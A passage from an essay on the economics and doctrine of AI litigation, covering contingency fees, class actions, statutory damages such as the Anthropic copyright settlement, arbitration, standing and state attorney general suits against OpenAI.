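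The incident count is also a weak measure of harm. One entry may concern a single person or millions, and many incidents happened outside the United States. The search terms for court opinions would miss an opinion that referred only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system." Those words are common in disputes over hiring and benefits, so the true share of discrimination opinions may be higher.

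Written federal opinions also leave out a great deal of litigation, including cases that settle before a judge writes anything and cases in state court. The 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI are therefore missing, so the study understates how much AI litigation concerns death and serious injury.

### Fees or legal doctrine

Families sue over deaths, but few lawsuits concern disinformation, which seldom causes any one person a large and provable loss. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the economics of contingency fees, but negligence law would produce much the same pattern even if lawyers charged no fees.

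Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Someone who carelessly causes a purely financial loss usually owes nothing, with exceptions such as an accountant's duty to a client. Courts adopted this limit partly because one mistake can cost many people money. They are also cautious about emotional harm. Depending on the state, a plaintiff may have to show that they had physical symptoms, were in physical danger, or saw a close relative injured. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to make a ruinous investment, or humiliated by an AI-generated fake, therefore has a weaker negligence claim than someone hit by a driverless car. Fraud, privacy and consumer protection laws fill some of the gaps, but each has its own requirements.

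Yu and Hutson explain their results mainly through legal doctrine. They note that negligence law requires actual harm, so a dangerous near miss gives nobody a claim. They also argue that discrimination plaintiffs often have to prove intent, which is very hard when an opaque system made the decision. Constitutional claims do require proof of intent, but federal employment law also allows some claims based on unequal effects. Finally, they cite Section 230, a federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit over the recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, and it did not decide whether the algorithm had caused harm.

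They also suggest that algorithmic discrimination is often too diffuse and varies too much from person to person for a class action, which leaves small claims that nobody can afford to bring alone. Many victims may also never find out that they were discriminated against, because applicants rejected by hiring software rarely learn how it scored anyone else.

Fees and doctrine are hard to separate because a lawyer considers them together. In the acceptance rule, a legal obstacle lowers the chance of winning and may add hours of argument. A lawyer who says "this case isn't worth it" could mean that the law is against the client, that the damages are too small, or both. The clearest way to tell these reasons apart is to ask whether the same lawyer would recommend the case to a client who could pay by the hour and would recover the full loss if it succeeded. If the law bars the claim, that client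 shouldn't sue either.

The reaction of Texas malpractice lawyers to the damages cap shows that potential fees affect which cases lawyers take, even when the standard of care stays the same. Nobody has run an equivalent test for AI claims, and the suits so far give only hints. Negligence law covers minor injuries as well as deaths, yet the chatbot suits involve deaths, psychosis and a pulmonary embolism, with few if any minor physical injuries. This favors the explanation that lawyers select cases for their fees. But nobody knows how many minor injuries chatbots cause, so their scarcity in court may mean only that they are rare.

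The three early plaintiffs who survived have psychiatric injuries, which are harder to recover for under negligence law, but lawyers took their cases anyway. This also suggests that lawyers will take legally doubtful cases when the injury is severe and other cases share the cost. The evidence is weak, though, because an advocacy organization helped to bring all three cases, and a diagnosed illness is easier to claim for than ordinary distress.

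A survey could better distinguish the effect of legal doctrine from the effect of fees. Garber and colleagues described hypothetical malpractice cases to lawyers, and the same method would work for AI claims if researchers varied the loss and the legal position separately. One case might involve a $1 million loss from a physical injury, and another the same loss from a chatbot's financial advice, with equal costs of proof. If lawyers accepted the first and refused the second, doctrine would explain the difference. Reducing the loss from the physical injury to $20,000 and keeping everything else the same would test the effect of fees.

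Researchers could also go back to the 150 opinions with individual plaintiffs and record who had a lawyer, who paid, and why each unsuccessful claim failed. If discrimination claims brought by nonprofit lawyers and by people representing themselves mostly failed because the plaintiffs could not show intent or because Section 230 protected the defendant, better fees would not have changed many of the outcomes. If those claims often survived challenges on these grounds but contingency-fee lawyers seldom brought any, the fee would look like the larger obstacle.

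If a court rules that ChatGPT is not a product, plaintiffs will lose their strict liability claims against OpenAI and will have to prove negligence, which takes more work and costs more. If fewer lawsuits follow, it will be hard to tell whether the narrower law or the higher cost caused the drop.

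## Ways to make small AI harms worth suing over

A negative-value claim can become worth bringing if lawyers combine it with others, or if a statute raises the amount a plaintiff can recover. Both methods suit small, traceable losses, such as the pricing algorithm's $40 overcharge.

### Combining a million claims

In a class action, a few customers sue on behalf of the rest, and the outcome covers everyone who doesn't opt out. The lawyers' fee, which a judge must approve, comes out of the whole recovery and is commonly 25 percent of it.

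Suppose the algorithm overcharged a million customers, so the company owes $40 million. The case will take $1.6 million of lawyers' time and $1 million in expenses, and the chance of winning is 40 percent. The expected cost is $2.2 million, which is the $1.6 million of time plus a 60 percent chance of losing the $1 million in expenses. The expected fee is $4 million, so the lawyers would take the case.

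That estimate assumes that the lawyers can probably get past class certification, the court's decision that the claims are alike enough to proceed as a class action. If doubt about certification halves the chance of winning, the expected fee falls to $2 million and the expected cost rises to $2.4 million, so the lawyers refuse the case. Statutory damages can reverse that decision. With these, the law sets a sum per violation, which the company owes without proof of the amount lost.

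| Owed to each customer | Chance of winning | Expected fee | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $40 (actual loss) | 40% | $4 million | $2.2 million | Accept |
| $40 (actual loss) | 20% | $2 million | $2.4 million | Refuse |
| $50 (statutory) | 20% | $2.5 million | $2.4 million | Accept |
| $1,000 (statutory) | 20% | $50 million | $2.4 million | Accept |

In this example, $50 is enough. At $1,000, or 25 times the loss, the company could owe $1 billion for taking $40 million, and it may pay a large settlement even if it expects to win.

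### How AI affects class certification

A federal court can generally certify a class seeking money only if it finds that the questions the members share outweigh the ones that differ from person to person. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. Thousands of managers had made those decisions at their own discretion, and the Court found nothing that tied their reasons together. If Walmart had used one program to make the decisions, the women could have tested it for bias and offered the result as evidence for all of them.

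Tenants have made a similar argument about RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They allege that competing landlords who followed the software were in effect fixing prices together. The defendants reply that each landlord was free to reject a recommendation. If landlords often did, the tenants' case starts to look like a dispute over many separate decisions again.

Chatbots can make class certification harder. A false statement on a web page is the same for every visitor, but a chatbot words its answers differently for each customer, partly because developers build in some randomness. If customers sue for deception, the judge may have to consider what the chatbot told each one. But human salespeople also vary what they say, so replacing them with a chatbot may not make certification any harder.

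Combining claims also lets people with larger losses share the cost of proof, as in the coordinated suits against OpenAI. In the case of the hospital software that missed a tumor, lawyers might use a second program to sort the claims. If experts established that the second program met medical standards, the lawyers could run every patient's old scan through it to find the tumors the first program should have caught. Each patient would still have to prove the harm the delay caused.

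Courts are wary of such shortcuts. The majority in *Wal-Mart* derided one statistical method as "Trial by Formula." In 2016, however, the Supreme Court let workers at Tyson Foods rely on average times that each worker could have used in an individual suit.

Legislators can make class certification easier by holding developers liable. A developer designs a hiring program once, while hundreds of employers may use it in different ways, so applicants' claims have more in common when they concern the design. The drawback is that the developer may have to pay for misuse it could not control. Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but only the state attorney general could enforce it, so applicants could not bring class actions under it.

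Legislators can also reduce what plaintiffs have to prove about causation. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that CVS broke a Massachusetts ban on lie detectors in hiring by using software to assess applicants' honesty in video interviews. On that theory, CVS is liable to every applicant who took the test, and none of them has to show that they would otherwise have got the job.

### Statutory damages in practice

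The case behind the largest AI class settlement so far combined simple proof with statutory damages. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The class action therefore concerned the downloading, and lawyers could check each title against lists of the downloaded files. They did not have to show that Claude had reproduced anyone's book.

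Copyright law sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. For the about 480,000 books in the class action against Anthropic, damages could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book before fees, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Edelson PC (2026), one of the firms involved, describes it as the largest reported recovery in an AI copyright case. Even a 10 percent fee would be $150 million. If the owners could have claimed only the price of the copy Anthropic should have bought, the case would have been worth perhaps $10 million. Owners who had not registered their copyrights in time could not claim statutory damages and were outside the class.

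Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act shows how well fixed damages work and how they can go wrong. The law requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over software that recognized faces in users' photos. The users did not have to show that the software had misidentified anyone.

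In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The paper opposes any new private right of action for AI, meaning a provision that lets individuals, and not only the government, sue under a statute. It argues that lawyers who earn money from each violation will hunt for technical breaches that hurt nobody. Goldberg manages the Washington office of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies.

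White Castle, a hamburger chain, faced up to $17 billion in damages because every fingerprint scan by about 9,500 employees counted as a separate violation. It settled for about $9.4 million, and in 2024 Illinois changed the law so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation. Under that rule, at $1,000 per employee, White Castle's exposure would have been about $9.5 million. Legislators can therefore prevent absurd totals without abolishing private lawsuits.

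Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study in which the average plaintiff in these class actions received $506 and the lawyers received $11.5 million. That compares one person's payment with the fee for a whole case. If the lawyers took a third of the total, the class would have received $23 million, twice the lawyers' fee.

There is better evidence that lawyers can profit at a class's expense. For *Class Action Dilemmas* (2000), Deborah Hensler and other RAND researchers examined ten class actions in detail. In three, the lawyers received more than all the class members combined. The lawyers want a fee and the defendant wants to end the case cheaply, while a customer owed $40 has little reason to check the settlement they negotiate. The researchers urged judges to examine settlements closely and to base fees on what class members actually receive.

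Basing lawyers' fees on the amount customers collect can discourage good cases too. Suppose the pricing company agrees to refund $40 million but makes customers fill in a form, and only 5 percent do, so customers collect $2 million. A 25 percent fee on the promised amount would be $10 million. On the amount collected, it would be $500,000, which wouldn't pay for the lawyers' time. If the company has to credit customers' accounts automatically, nearly everyone gets the money, and a fee based on the amount collected can pay for the lawyers' work. This should be possible for many algorithmic overcharges, since the company already has the records.

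### Whether to leave enforcement to the government

Goldberg and Hansen would give attorneys general sole power to enforce new AI laws. Government lawyers can investigate before they sue and can let a company fix an honest mistake. California's attorney general reported that 75 percent of companies that received a notice under the state's privacy law came into compliance. Goldberg and Hansen add that a class settlement can end a seriously injured person's claim in return for a small payment.

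A customer who loses $40 to an AI error can already sue under existing law, as opponents of a new private right of action argue, but can't afford to. Requiring the customer to first give the company notice to fix the algorithm wouldn't return the money, and a company that expects a warning has less reason to look for errors. Government enforcement offices are also small. In Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025), Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, says his consumer team has "six or seven lawyers" on any given day. Limiting a private right of action to a modest payment per person looks like a better response to abusive lawsuits than having no private right at all.

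In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes an alternative to some lawsuits: letting developers of the most advanced AI volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorizes. In return, the law would protect them from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Inspection can prevent an injury, and it avoids the expense of proving fault case by case. In the overcharge case, lawyers' fees alone take a quarter of the customers' recovery.

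However, an inspection doesn't compensate anyone, and the protection would remove a reason for developers to take more care than the inspectors require. Ball's proposal would also not affect most small claims, because the protection does not cover consumer protection or civil rights laws. The protection matters more for suits like those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which a user harmed other people.

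### Arbitration and the need for a concrete injury

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to join a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to about $30 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced AT&T's clause, although California's courts had refused to enforce many like it. Under such a clause, each customer of the pricing company would have to bring a separate claim for $40.

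Lawyers can partly get around arbitration clauses by signing up thousands of customers or workers and filing all their claims at once, which can be expensive for a company that has promised to pay the arbitrators. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, at an initial cost of about $9.5 million in fees. Companies have since rewritten their terms to process such claims in batches. Lawyers must also find and sign up each client, which is hard to justify for a $40 claim but may be worthwhile if a statute provides $1,000.

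Arbitration clauses generally bind only people who agreed to them, so they did not block the lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had taken from pirate sites.

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must also have standing, which the Constitution grants only to people with a concrete injury. Congress can't meet that requirement just by entitling people to a payment when a law is violated. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a website that had published false information about him. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to reconsider whether his injury was concrete, and in 2017 the appeals court let him continue. Goldberg and Hansen write incorrectly that the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed.

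In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses, but not for the 6,332 whose misleading files had stayed with the agency. If an AI system wrongly labeled people as fraud risks, courts could likewise allow damages only for those whose labels had been shared.

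The pricing company's customers would easily meet the concrete injury requirement for standing, since they lost $40. State courts can set their own standing rules, so a claim that fails in federal court may still proceed in Illinois.

### Harms that only a group can prove

Combining claims isn't enough when nobody can tell which people an algorithm harmed. If a social media algorithm caused two of every twelve eating disorders, a lawsuit combining twelve thousand patients' claims would still leave each patient short of the usual standard of proof.

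In the 1980s David Rosenberg, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a solution to the same difficulty with toxic chemicals. The company would pay for the share of the illness it caused, and all the patients would divide the money. If the company caused two of every twelve cases and each case costs $60,000, it owes $120,000 for every twelve patients, and each receives $10,000. For twelve thousand patients, the total is $120 million, which would interest many lawyers. The company pays only for the harm it did, but ten of every twelve patients receive money for an illness it did not cause, while the other two get a sixth of their loss. Courts have been reluctant to adopt this without legislation.

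It can also be hard to identify the people a biased algorithm harmed. A group of applicants may be able to show that hiring software rejected too many of them, but not which ones should have got through. Running the applications through a fair program may not identify them, because two equally fair programs can choose different people. With the missed tumors, doctors can at least check the second program's answers against the patients' later diagnoses. A legislature could instead award a fixed sum to everyone the biased software assessed, but the company might then pay for far more harm than it caused.

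Sometimes an individual has no claim even in theory. A language model may work just as well if any one obscure novel is left out of its training data, but be useless if all of them are. If authors sue for the profits that came from their books, each author's share may therefore be zero. A class action can't ordinarily create a claim that none of its members has, so recovering those profits as a group would need a new law or an inventive judge. Statutory damages avoid the problem by awarding an amount for each book that doesn't depend on its share of the profits.

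### When the state is the client

A state attorney general does not need a certified class, and customers' arbitration clauses do not bind the state. Consumer protection laws usually let the state collect a penalty for each deceptive act without proof of anyone's loss. In Florida the penalty for a willful violation can reach $10,000, so 100,000 violations could in theory cost $1 billion. This is a considerable advantage when harm can be proved only statistically, because a state that sues over false safety claims does not have to identify the users who became ill.

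Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits, mainly alleging that the company deceived the public about ChatGPT's safety. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks they filed separately so that local juries could hear the cases. Each suit follows its own state's law. Montana alleges that OpenAI collected minors' data without consent, for instance, and Arkansas adds claims of negligence and defective design.

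The eight states want court orders as well as money. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's parental controls and other protections for young users. Texas later brought its own consumer protection suit, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

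California followed in November with a suit that calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. Private individuals generally can't sue over one unless their injury differs in kind from everyone else's, so it is the closest match for public harms with no individual claimant. But courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not think nuisance law covered the sale of a lawful product. California's claim also concerns danger to the public, which fits nuisance law more easily than a loss of trust in elections does.

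States can hire private firms for these cases on a contingency fee. The firm does most of the work, while the attorney general remains in charge. California's Supreme Court approved such an arrangement for a public nuisance case in 2010, provided that government lawyers kept control. Bloomberg Government traces the practice to the tobacco suits of the late 1990s and reports that Edelson typically charges states 20 percent. Hilgers says small states favor these fees to avoid risking taxpayers' money. The firm still has to expect a profit, but the recovery can now include penalties that no private client could claim.

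It is unclear whether the October suits work this way. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages, but it does not name the lawyers or say how they are paid. Florida's outside counsel is a plaintiffs' firm, Keller Postman, whose announcement of the suit does not mention its fee. The suits are an example of states and private lawyers working together against an AI company, but these sources do not establish that contingency fees made this possible.

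The prospect of money may have encouraged eight states to sue OpenAI over child safety. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, links the suits to a $16.7 billion settlement that Meta had reached with states over social media addiction. The post counts about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI, plus 29 over copyright, and argues that bankruptcy has become a real possibility. If OpenAI can't pay everyone, a large penalty paid to a state could leave less for the families who are suing.

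Paying the state's lawyers a percentage also brings back the problem that a lawyer can't take a share of a change in a company's behavior. Texas's privacy settlement with Google was worth $1.38 billion, and the state's outside firm stood to earn as much as $371 million, but the settlement did not require Google to change its business practices. Law firms also have some influence over which cases states pursue. Douglas Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland, told Bloomberg Government that firms "always shop cases" to his successors.
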